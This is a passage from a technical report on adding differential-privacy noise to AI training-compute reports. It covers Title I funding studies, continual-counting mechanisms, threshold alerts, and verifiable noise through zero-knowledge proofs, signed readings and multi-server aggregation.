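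They found a partial remedy that leaves the published counts unchanged. Officials would calculate the probability that the true count qualifies, rather than apply the rule directly to the noisy count, and could act even when that probability was fairly low. At ε = 1, this raised the lowest rate of correct results from about 55% to 80%, but the number of places that qualified wrongly rose from 334 to 870. Lowering the trigger for a compute report would similarly miss fewer cases that should be reported but include more that shouldn't. Both approaches require the exact formula for the noise. Differential privacy allows the publisher to disclose it, whereas the Census Bureau had to keep some details of its 2010 method secret, including how often it swapped households' records.

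The US government's Title I programme gives school districts money according to their number of poor children. Pujol and colleagues simulated this funding with Laplace noise added to the counts, and rounded negative counts up to zero. The rounding removed some of the downward errors and left the upward ones. At ε = 0.1, the smallest districts in Michigan received about ten times their proper share on average, while large districts lost a little. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) later proved that several such decisions are inherently biased when they rely on differentially private data.

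A regulator adding up compute reports could make the same mistake. Suppose 100 idle clusters each report a total of zero plus noise with b = 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator replaces every negative total with zero because negative compute is impossible. Each cluster then contributes 5 × 10^23 FLOP on average, so together they appear to have performed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To avoid this error, the regulator should keep the negative totals when it adds up the reports.

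Steed and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, asked how much privacy noise matters when the underlying data are already inaccurate. Nobody knows the true number of poor children in each district, so they treated the official estimates as the truth. They simulated data error by drawing new estimates at random around the official ones, using the Census Bureau's uncertainty figures. They then calculated how much money districts would fail to receive, first with data error alone and then with privacy noise at ε = 0.1 added.

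Data error alone cost districts $1.058 billion, and adding noise raised this by 4.8%, to $1.109 billion. Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, criticised the simulation for using a statistically inferior estimate of the true counts and making inconsistent assumptions. One of their two alternatives gave almost the same figures. The other more than doubled the loss from data error, to $2.385 billion, and noise added 1.8% to that. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023), in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, called the proposal a valuable improvement. The disagreement barely affects the conclusion about privacy, because the noise adds between $44 million and $51 million in all three versions.

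In compute reports, too, added noise may be small compared with the errors already present. Suppose errors in a provider's estimate have a standard deviation of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model near the EU threshold. Noise with b = 10^24 has a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10^24. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is 3.3 × 10^24, only about a tenth more than without noise. Noise on this scale would hardly matter for a cluster's annual total estimated from energy readings, because the operator could be hiding 1.9 × 10^26 operations even under the strictest conditions.

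The comparison has limits, because a school district that loses 1% of its grant suffers a small harm, while a model placed on the wrong side of a legal threshold faces different duties. Some Title I grants also have cut-offs. A presentation archived by the National Academies compares which districts qualify under published census counts and under a differentially private version. For one type of grant, both versions gave the same result for 99.6% of the districts that qualified on the published counts, but for only 94.3% of those that did not. Most districts were far from the cut-off, but AI developers may aim just below a compute threshold, where noise is most likely to change the result.

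### Rounding instead of noise

The US Department of Commerce has since banned added noise in new publications of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June 2026. The order requires these agencies to prefer "coarsening", which includes rounding, grouping and giving ranges, and allows them to withhold figures as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau cites concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The order would not stop another agency from accepting noisy compute reports, but a regulator would probably hear the same complaints from companies near the threshold.

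Giving up noise also has drawbacks. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the Census Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of its largest household survey, and they expect less detailed data for small and rural communities. They also report objections from statisticians, who say the agencies' experts should choose the method. The Bureau expects no change to the poverty estimates used for Title I.

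For a single check against a compute threshold, coarsening the total may work better than adding noise to it. Reporting only whether a model's compute is above or below 10^25 FLOP, as the signed statements planned for FlexHEG would, reveals little to a competitor. It also leaves no doubt about which side of the threshold the model is on, except for doubt caused by errors in the underlying estimate.

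Such a report does not satisfy differential privacy for any value of ε. If the true total is just below the threshold, one more chip-hour can change the probability of a "yes" from zero to one, and differential privacy requires those two probabilities to be within a finite factor of each other. A competitor could exploit this only if it knew the rest of the total almost exactly. That is a realistic danger in a census, which publishes billions of overlapping counts about the same people, but much less of one for a single yes-or-no answer about one model.

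## Noise in repeated reports: daily, hourly and continuous totals

Added noise can fail to hide a training run if the operator publishes the same total more than once with new noise each time. Suppose the example cluster's operator wants to hide a June run of 10^25 FLOP and adds noise with b = 10^25 to the month's total, which protects the run at ε = 1. If it publishes the total every day for 30 days with new noise each time, a competitor can average the 30 figures. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the competitor can clearly detect the run.

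At worst, the privacy losses of separate reports add up, as Dwork, Naor and colleagues explain in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010). Thirty reports at ε = 1 can lose as much privacy as one report at ε = 30. If a total never changes, the operator can draw the noise once and repeat the same figure, but a running total changes with every report, so it needs new noise each time.

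### Which units lose privacy

Losses add up only for a protected unit that affects more than one report. A chip-hour on Monday does not affect Tuesday's total. Digalakis explains that when reports cover separate data, the overall loss is the largest of the individual losses, not their sum. A year of daily totals at ε = 1 therefore still protects each chip-hour at ε = 1.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish event-level privacy, which hides one event, from user-level privacy, which hides everything a person ever did. They give the example of a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms. Event-level privacy is enough there because most people visit once, but it would do little for a search engine's users, who come back constantly. In a compute report, event-level privacy would hide a single chip-hour, while hiding a customer or a months-long training run would take something like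 user-level privacy.

If the operator adds Laplace noise of scale b to every figure, one formula covers all these cases:

ε = (total change the unit can make to all the figures) / b

The table applies it to a year of daily totals with b = 10^24 FLOP.

| Protected unit | Total change over the year (FLOP) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| One chip-hour at peak speed | 3.6 × 10^18 | 0.0000036 |
| One job of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 1 |
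| A customer with 1,000 chips all year, at peak speed | 3.2 × 10^25 | 32 |
| A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 100 |

The run adds about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to each daily total, which is less than the standard deviation of the daily noise (1.4 × 10^24). Over 90 days, the run adds 10^26 FLOP, while the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 × 10^25. Daily noise can therefore hide a run's compute on any one day and still leave the whole run easy to detect. This helps a regulator looking for large runs, but a competitor can add up the totals too.

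To protect the customer at ε = 1, the operator would need to add noise of scale b = 3.2 × 10^25 to every daily figure, about nine times what the whole cluster produces in a day. This difficulty also arises outside compute. Dong, Luo and Yi note in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy* that the original user-level methods had weak accuracy guarantees.

An operator also needs more noise to hide the date of a job. Moving a job from Monday to Tuesday lowers one total and raises another, so the change counts twice. Digalakis points out that the rule for separate data fails here. With b = 10^24, hiding whether a job of 10^24 FLOP ran gives ε = 1, but hiding which of two days it ran on gives ε = 2.

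### Two ways to keep a running total

From here on, D is the most that one protected unit can change all the windows' exact totals, added together. The simplest way to publish a running total is to add fresh noise with b = D/ε to each window's figure and let readers add the figures up. One Laplace number has a standard deviation of √2 × b, and the errors are independent, so after n windows the running total has a standard deviation of

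√(2n) × D/ε.

The error quadruples when the number of windows rises sixteenfold, which is a problem if reports are very frequent. Dwork and colleagues found a method, now called the binary tree mechanism, whose error grows far more slowly. Chan, Shi and Song found it independently in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (2010).

The idea is to put noise on subtotals of different lengths, so that any running total needs only a few of them. For eight days, the subtotals are:

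| Length | Days covered |
|---|---|
| One day | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Two days | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Four days | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Eight days | 1–8 |

To publish the total for the first seven days, the operator adds the noisy subtotals for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7. These blocks match seven written as a sum of powers of two, 4 + 2 + 1, and any other number of days can be split in the same way. Each subtotal is complete by the time the operator needs it, so the method works while the data are still arriving.

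However, each day belongs to four subtotals. A chip-hour on day 3 counts toward the subtotals for day 3, days 3–4, days 1–4 and days 1–8, so the total change across them is 4D and each subtotal needs noise with b = 4D/ε. The next table gives the standard deviation of each running total in multiples of D/ε.

| After day | Subtotals added | Binary tree | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
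| 2 | 1–2 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

With eight windows, the tree gives a larger error than fresh noise on every day, but doubling the number of windows adds only one level. With L levels and m subtotals in the sum, the standard deviation is L × √(2m) × D/ε, where m is at most L. The tree's worst error falls below that of fresh noise at roughly 1,000 windows, which is almost three years of daily reports or six weeks of hourly ones.

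### A year of reports

For a full year, the tree in Harrison and Leeman has 9 levels with daily reports, 14 with hourly reports and 25 with one report per second. The table compares fresh noise at the end of the year with the tree's noise at its worst moment. The last two columns apply the results to a protected chip-hour at peak speed and ε = 1.

| Reports | Fresh noise (× D/ε) | Binary tree (× D/ε) | Fresh noise (FLOP) | Binary tree (FLOP) |
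|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 27 | 36 | 9.7 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Hourly | 132 | 71 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| Every second | 7,900 | 173 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 6.2 × 10^20 |

Some versions of the tree add a level for a subtotal that is never complete within the year, which raises the tree's three figures to 40, 76 and 180.

The last row applies even though a chip-hour spans 3,600 one-second windows, because the chip-hour's changes to those windows add up to no more than D. The largest error in the table is 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 12 minutes of the example cluster's work and 0.3% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An operator that only needs to protect chip-hours can report as often as it likes by either method.

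Protecting a job of 10^24 FLOP requires much more noise. The noise in a single annual total would have a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. For a running total with daily reports, the standard deviation would reach 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with fresh noise and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the tree, both above the EU threshold. With a report every second, it would be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP even with the tree, which is above the US states' threshold. A regulator who mainly needs the annual figure should therefore ask for that figure alone, or have the operator add separate noise to it.

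Daily reports are better suited to checking short periods, and fresh noise has a clear advantage there. The run hidden behind three days of false maintenance in early March used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. With fresh noise that protects jobs of 10^24 FLOP, the sum of the three daily figures has a standard deviation of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reports would probably expose the false claim. With the tree, the total for the same three days comes from two subtotals, and their combined noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is large enough to hide the run.

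Fresh noise also leaves less data to steal, because the operator can delete each exact figure as soon as it has added the noise. Dwork and colleagues designed their version of the tree to stay private if a subpoena or break-in exposes the counter's memory once. They also proved that if a counter stays private even when intruders see its memory after every one of n windows, its error must grow at least in proportion to √n. The error from fresh noise already grows at that rate.

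An operator doesn't have to choose between these two extremes. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Count on Your Elders*, studied trees that divide each period into more than two parts. Such a tree has fewer levels, so each subtotal needs less noise, but a running total may need more subtotals. The ordinary calendar is a tree of this kind. If the operator adds noise to daily and monthly totals, each chip-hour affects two figures and b is 2D/ε. The worst running total comes on 30 December, from 11 months and 30 days, with a standard deviation of

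2 × √(2 × 41) × D/ε ≈ 18 × D/ε.

This method has a lower error than both methods in the table. Adding hourly totals as a third level gives an error of 34 × D/ε for hourly reports, and also adding totals for each minute and second gives 95 × D/ε for a report every second. Both are about half the binary tree's error.

Andersson and colleagues reduce the error further by subtraction. Suppose a tree groups nine days into threes. The total for the first eight days would normally need two groups of three and two single days. The operator can instead subtract day 9 from the nine-day subtotal, which uses two noisy numbers instead of four and halves the variance. It can do this on day 8, because day 9's computation appears in both numbers and cancels out, and the operator can draw the noise for both in advance.

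### How much better could any method be?

For 16 years nobody knew whether a fundamentally better method than the tree existed. Dwork and colleagues had proved in 2010 that the error must grow at least as fast as log n, where n is the number of windows, but the tree's largest error grows as (log n)². Harrison and Leeman closed the gap in a paper first posted in September 2026. They proved that for every ε-differentially private method there is some sequence of data on which

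- the expected largest error over all n windows is at least c × log²(nε) / ε;
- the average squared error is at least c × log³(nε) / ε².

Here c is a fixed constant, ε is at most 1, and errors are in multiples of D. The tree matches both rates, although for very small ε it first has to merge neighbouring windows into blocks. Knowing the whole year's data in advance doesn't improve these rates. Using the looser definition of differential privacy, with a small probability δ, doesn't improve them either unless δ is larger than about 1/n.

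In the proof, someone searches for a hidden change in a year of windows, each randomly busy or idle. A block of k neighbouring windows at an unknown date switches from one state to the other, which shifts every later running total by k. The searcher knows the record with the switch, subtracts its true running totals from the published ones, and looks for the date at which a gap of k appears. The searcher divides the year into quarters, compares the average gap in alternate quarters, and repeats this inside the most promising quarter. If the published totals were very accurate, this search would usually succeed. But privacy for a group of k units limits its success rate to at most e^(kε) times that of a blind guess, so the totals can't be that accurate.

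In *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026), Upadhyay credits the original proof to OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra and fills in steps that the first version left out. Harrison and Leeman say in their November revision that they used Astra and several of Google's Gemini models interactively and checked the results themselves.

Harrison and Leeman started from work by Bairaktari and Larsen, who had raised the lower bound to (log n)^1.5 in July. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen independently proved the full (log n)² lower bound in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026). Upadhyay recalls that they had privately mentioned having such a proof before Harrison and Leeman's paper appeared. Only Harrison and Leeman's paper also settles the squared error.

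"Optimal" here refers to how fast the error grows as n becomes very large. Harrison and Leeman's proof applies only when nε is at least e^5500, a number with 2,389 digits. Even a report every second for a year would make n about 3.2 × 10^7, so the theorem gives no minimum error for any realistic reporting scheme. It also allows a method to beat the tree by any fixed factor, as the calendar version does.

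The best known factor is considerably larger. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) uses a computer search to find good combinations of noisy sums over a short period, then extends them to longer ones. For large n, the worst squared error is about 25 times smaller than the binary tree's, so the standard deviation is about five times smaller. For 365 daily reports, the paper's leading term would give about 7 × D/ε instead of 36. This is only a rough estimate because the formula omits smaller terms that could matter at this size. Even 7 × D/ε would be 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a protected job of 10^24, too much for a reliable check against the EU threshold.

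### Announcing only that a total has crossed a threshold

A regulator may only need to know when the running total passes 10^26 FLOP, in which case the operator could report "not yet" until then. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries*, call this the threshold monitor problem. In their version, the answer must be "not yet" below half the threshold and "crossed" at or above the full threshold. Either answer is acceptable in between.

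They solve it with an algorithm from 2009 called AboveThreshold:

1. At the start, the operator draws one random number, adds it to the trigger and keeps the result secret.
2. At each check, it adds fresh noise to the exact running total and compares the sum with the secret trigger.
3. If the sum is lower, it publishes "not yet". Otherwise it publishes "crossed" and stops.

However many times the operator answers "not yet", the total privacy loss is only as large as for a single question. This depends on keeping the trigger secret and using the same one for every check. Dwork and colleagues warn that silence can be informative. If every check used only its own fresh noise, m quiet checks in a row could be up to e^(mε) times as likely under one set of data as under another. A shared random trigger prevents this build-up because a small shift in the trigger can offset the protected unit's effect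 on all the quiet checks at once.

The table below estimates the band of totals for which an alert is unreliable. Removing one unit can only lower the running totals, so noise with b = 2D/ε is enough for both the trigger and the checks. The estimates assume the regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year and a 5% chance that a check misses a total exactly at the threshold. The first row is for an ordinary noisy total published once.

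| Checks in a year | Width of the band (× D/ε) | For a job of 10^24 FLOP at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Daily | 25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Hourly | 31 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Every second | 47 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

Using a daily running total with fresh noise for the same purpose would give a band of nearly 100 × D/ε, about four times as wide as the alert's. Going from daily checks to one every second multiplies the number of checks by 86,400 but slightly less than doubles the alert's band.

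Daily alerts that protect jobs of 10^24 FLOP would be workable for the US states' threshold, where the band runs from 7.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The example cluster crosses that band in about a week at full speed. But for the EU threshold, the band is two and a half times the threshold. By Cohen and colleagues' standard, which allows a band of half the threshold, daily alerts could protect jobs of up to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the EU and 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the US states.

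The error has to grow somewhat with the number of checks. Cohen and colleagues proved that at ε = 0.1 and a suitably small δ, no method can reliably monitor a threshold of only ½ log T units over T checks. The error grows because the operator has to answer each check immediately. If the operator could wait until the end of the year and then publish the time at which the total crossed the threshold, the error would hardly depend on the number of checks.

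An alert also has to track the right total. An alert set at the EU threshold for the whole example cluster would go off in the first week of January even if the cluster only answered users, and the regulator would learn nothing from it for the rest of the year.

The operator could restart the count from zero after each alert. With a threshold of 10^26, the cluster would trigger about 12 alerts a year. Each chip-hour would fall into only one counting period, so its privacy loss would stay at ε. But a customer active all year would appear in all 13 periods, including the unfinished last one, and their privacy loss could reach 13ε.

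A separate alert for each model would avoid this but would require attributing compute to each model. Neither such an alert nor a single noisy report could hide a whole run from competitors while still reliably revealing it to the regulator.

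## Proving that the noise is honest

An operator that adds its own noise can choose whatever noise suits it. Suppose the example cluster trains a model with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, and the operator is supposed to add Laplace noise with b = 10^24 before reporting the total. The regulator investigates any reported total of 7.7 × 10^24 or more. Correctly drawn noise would put the total below that figure only 3.4% of the time. A dishonest operator can subtract 3 × 10^24 and report 7.4 × 10^24. It could also rerun the correct noise program, about 30 times on average, until the total falls below the figure. Either way, it can claim that the low total was due to chance, and the regulator can't show otherwise.

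Making the operator reveal the noise would expose the cheating but also undo the privacy, because anyone who knows that the noise was −3 × 10^24 can subtract it to recover the true total. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, Biswas and Cormode (2023) propose that whoever publishes a noisy figure attach a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces readers that the figure equals the true total plus noise from the correct distribution, and reveals nothing else.

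Honest operators also have reason to want the noise checked, because an attacker may have tampered with the software that adds it. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) describes a 2026 finding by the same researchers that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a differential privacy library. The backdoor weakens the privacy protection as much as the attacker likes, and nobody outside can detect it from the results.

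### Noise from coins that neither side controls

Biswas and Cormode's protocol publishes a count, so the operator must first convert the compute total into one. The operator can divide the month into slots of about four minutes, long enough for the example cluster to perform 10^22 FLOP, and mark each slot 1 if the cluster spent it training the model and 0 if not. The model's total is then 1,040 slots, and the EU threshold is 1,000.

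The operator begins by sending the regulator a commitment to each of these marks. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the regulator can't see the number inside, and the operator can't change it later. Biswas and Cormode use the formula

Com(x, r) = g^x × h^r

where x is the number to hide, r is a random number that disguises it, and g and h are public. The calculation takes place in a number system where finding an exponent is too hard for any practical computer. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, because the exponents add. The regulator can therefore combine thousands of envelopes into one that holds the total, without opening any.

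The noise comes from adding up many random bits, as follows:

1. The operator privately chooses a long list of bits, each 0 or 1, and sends a commitment to each one. It also proves that every envelope holds a 0 or a 1, without revealing which. Otherwise it could put −300 in one of them.
2. The operator and the regulator flip one public coin for each bit. To do this, each side commits to a large random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the coin. The coin is fair if at least one side chose its number at random.
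3. Wherever the coin shows 1, the operator switches its private bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Wherever it shows 0, the bit stays as it was.
4. The operator adds the final bits to the true count. It publishes the result, together with the combined disguising number.
5. The regulator makes the same switches on the sealed commitments, multiplies everything together, and checks that the product is a commitment to the published result.

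With four bits, the noise might come out like this:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's private bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Public coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Final bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The operator would publish 1,043. Four fair bits add up to 2 on average, so readers subtract 2 and get 1,041. The regulator sees only the row of public coins, which doesn't reveal the final bits. The operator can't bias the final bits because it had to commit to its private bits before the public coins were flipped. Even if it chose all zeros, the public coins would make half the final bits 1 on average.

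The operator learns the noise before publishing, so it could claim a computer failure whenever the noise is unhelpful and ask to start again. Biswas and Cormode don't count quitting early as a breach, since the other side notices at once and ignores the output. A regulator would need a stricter rule, such as treating an abandoned report as a total above the threshold, because unlimited restarts would once more let the operator choose its noise.

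The guarantee also assumes limits on computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that no such protocol can withstand both an operator and a regulator with unlimited computing power. With their formula, an operator who found the hidden exponents could open an envelope to a different number from the one sealed in it.

### What the proof costs in time and accuracy

Biswas and Cormode (2023) timed the protocol on one core of an Apple M1 computer for the conference version of this work, *Interactive Proofs For Differentially Private Counting*. They used a million inputs and 262,144 noise bits, which give ε = 0.095 with δ = 10^−10.

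| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Verifier checks that every input is 0 or 1 | 169 seconds |
| Prover commits to the noise bits and proves each is 0 or 1 | 53 seconds |
| Verifier checks those proofs | 45 seconds |
| Both sides flip the public coins | 33 seconds |
| Prover adds everything up | 0.08 seconds |
| Verifier checks the published result | 0.19 seconds |

Five minutes is negligible for a monthly report, but the number of bits grows with 1/ε². Protecting a job of 10^24 FLOP (100 slots) at ε = 1 requires an ε of 0.01 for each slot. Biswas and Cormode's formula then gives about 24 million bits, which would take a little over three hours on the same core.

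Accuracy is the more serious difficulty. The sum of 24 million fair bits has a standard deviation of about 2,400 slots, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU threshold and 17 times the standard deviation of Laplace noise at the same ε. Because the formula is cautious, a tighter calculation would require less noise, but still several times more than Laplace. The original protocol would prove that the noise was generated honestly, but so much noise would make the reported figure almost useless for a check against the EU threshold.

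Sun and He removed most of this penalty by designing a proof for Laplace noise rounded to whole numbers. This noise is the difference between two random whole numbers, and each binary digit of those numbers behaves like a separate biased coin. In the example, about 12 digits for each number would replace the 24 million bits. Each digit takes several fair coin flips to produce, and the operator and the verifier again both contribute randomness. In Sun and He's measurements, proofs were between 50 and about 4 million times faster to produce than with the earlier protocol, with the largest gains at small ε. The published figures had almost the same errors as with ideal noise.

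Checking can also be very fast. In *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms*, Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) report a test on 7,000 census records in which they answered a query in 1.6 milliseconds and verified it in 0.038 milliseconds. They approach the problem from the side of law enforcement because they doubt that institutions will adopt privacy methods widely unless someone can enforce them.

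All of this applies most directly to a single total. Sun and He leave more interactive methods to future work. These include joint versions of the technique behind AboveThreshold, which reveals only that a running total has crossed a limit.

### Who else could add the noise

The regulator can avoid the proof by taking the exact total and adding the noise itself before publishing. An independent auditor could do the same and pass only the noisy figure to the regulator. Both arrangements need very little cryptography, but they reveal the exact total to someone outside the operator. An auditor paid by the operator might also be tempted to redraw the noise until the figure suits the operator.

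Several servers can also work out the total together without any of them seeing it. Suppose the developer trained its model on three companies' clouds, using 400, 340 and 300 slots. Each company splits its figure into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers.

| | Server A receives | Server B receives | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 812 | −412 | 400 |
| Company 2 | −155 | 495 | 340 |
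| Company 3 | 96 | 204 | 300 |
| Sum | 753 | 287 | 1,040 |

Each server adds noise to its own sum and publishes the result, and the regulator adds the two results. Real systems draw the shares from such a large range of numbers that one share alone reveals nothing. This arrangement suits runs split between clouds because no company has to show its figures to a competitor. However, all three companies still have to recognise the customer as the same developer.

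Each server has to add enough noise to protect the total by itself, in case the other secretly adds none. When both servers are honest, the standard deviation of the combined noise is therefore about 41% higher than necessary. Sun and He point out a subtler trick, in which one server draws noise r and the other uses −r. Each value looks random when checked alone, but the two cancel out and reveal the exact total. Their protocol prevents this by having the verifier contribute separate randomness to each server's noise.

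A dishonest server can also tamper with the data. Biswas and Cormode show that in two existing systems, Prio and Poplar, one corrupt server can make an honest participant's data fail the validity test without the other servers being able to detect it. In the example, losing Company 1's data would cut the total from 1,040 slots to 640. Biswas and Cormode's own protocol prevents this by making the commitments public, so everyone can see which inputs belong in the total, but this makes checking each participant's input roughly ten times slower.

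| Who adds the noise | Who sees the exact total, besides the developer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, without a proof | Nobody | The operator can choose the noise |
| Operator, with a proof | Nobody | The operator can refuse to finish |
| Regulator | The regulator | The public has to trust the regulator |
| Independent auditor | The auditor | The auditor may favour its client |
| Several servers, with proofs | Nobody, unless all the servers collude | A server can refuse to finish |

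Splitting the work among servers protects the total only if the servers belong to different organisations, because an operator that owned them all could put the shares back together at any time.

### Correct arithmetic on false readings

An operator can produce a valid proof from false data. If it marks the three-day training run as idle time, it commits to 1,040 zeros, adds the noise correctly and passes every check. Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen (2024), in *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity in the Local and Shuffle Model*, note that Biswas and Cormode check only whether each input lies in the permitted range, which always includes zero. Kwon (2025), in *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, gives a proof for noisy medians but assumes that everyone who supplies data is honest.

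The usual remedy is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) applies it to surveys. A respondent proves that a noisy answer about their age came from an identity card signed by the government, without showing the card. Bontekoe and colleagues extend the idea to sensors. They assume that a trusted component, such as the chip inside an electricity meter, signs each raw reading, and that an attacker may control all the software after that point. Each device took less than two seconds to produce a proof, and the server took 5 to 7 milliseconds to check it. At 7 milliseconds per proof, one server could check a reading from each of the example cluster's 100,000 chips in about 12 minutes.

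Each device in this scheme adds its own noise, which protects only that device. A compute report has to hide whole jobs, so it would use the scheme's signatures but add the noise to the total.

*Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed meter readings can be used to check data centres' claims about carbon emissions. An electricity meter signs its readings, the manufacturer vouches for the meter's key, and a recognised authority vouches for the manufacturer. The data centre can then prove that it calculated a customer's emissions from genuine readings without revealing them. The design assumes that nobody has bypassed the meter, which is fairly reasonable because the electricity supplier also uses it for billing. For compute, however, even a genuine energy reading is consistent with a wide range of FLOP totals. Signed operation counts would be better evidence,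 but they require tamper-resistant counters in the chips.

A signature also doesn't help with readings that never arrive. Man and colleagues accept that nobody can validate missing data, and suggest tying carbon accounts to financial ones to make omissions harder. For a compute report, the regulator could keep a register of chips and count every missing chip-hour as if the chip had run at peak speed. If 1% of the example cluster's chips failed to report for 30 days, this rule would add 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to the total, so an operator would gain nothing by withholding their readings. The rule wouldn't cover chips that are missing from the register.

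Even a genuine reading from every chip would not show which model the chip was training. Man and colleagues propose a partial check for customers' shares of a data centre's energy, which is that the shares should add up to 100%. They leave the proof of this to future work. Applying the same rule to compute would stop an operator from omitting part of the example run. But if the run took 10% of the month's computation, the operator could falsely attribute 3% to answering users and only 7% to the model, and the shares would still add up to 100%.

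### When only the regulator reads the report

Noise hides a figure's exact value from its readers. If the only reader is a regulator legally bound to secrecy, the operator gains little from the noise, and the regulator can't clearly tell whether a total near the threshold exceeds it. The best argument for noise here is that secrecy can fail. If hackers broke in or an official left to work for a competitor, noise added before the figure reached the regulator would still protect it. That could matter for years of linked reports about one customer, but it seems a weak reason to blur a single total that decides whether the law applies.

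An operator that distrusts the regulator's security has a better option than adding noise. After committing to signed readings, it could prove in zero knowledge that they add up to less than 10^25 FLOP. Munilla Garrido and colleagues explain that modern proof systems can prove that almost any program ran correctly, and this program would only need to add numbers and compare the sum with a limit. The regulator would get the same yes-or-no answer as from FlexHEG's signed statements.

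Publication is different because competitors have no duty of secrecy. If the regulator checks the exact total in private and publishes a noisy version, it could run Biswas and Cormode's protocol itself to show that it hadn't favoured anyone. Biswas and Cormode mention Alabama's 2021 lawsuit over the errors that noise introduced into the US census as a reason for public proof. A proof would address suspicions that officials had picked the noise, but not complaints that the published numbers were inaccurate.

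The case for both noise and proofs is stronger when states share totals with each other. A foreign government may pass an exact figure to its own AI companies, and the developer's home courts could do little about it. The foreign government also has no reason to trust noise added by the developer or the developer's regulator. It can guard against dishonest noise by taking part in the public coin flips, which are fair as long as one participant is honest. The coin flips don't protect it against false readings, because the chips and meters are on the other state's territory, so it would also need to trust the devices that sign the readings.
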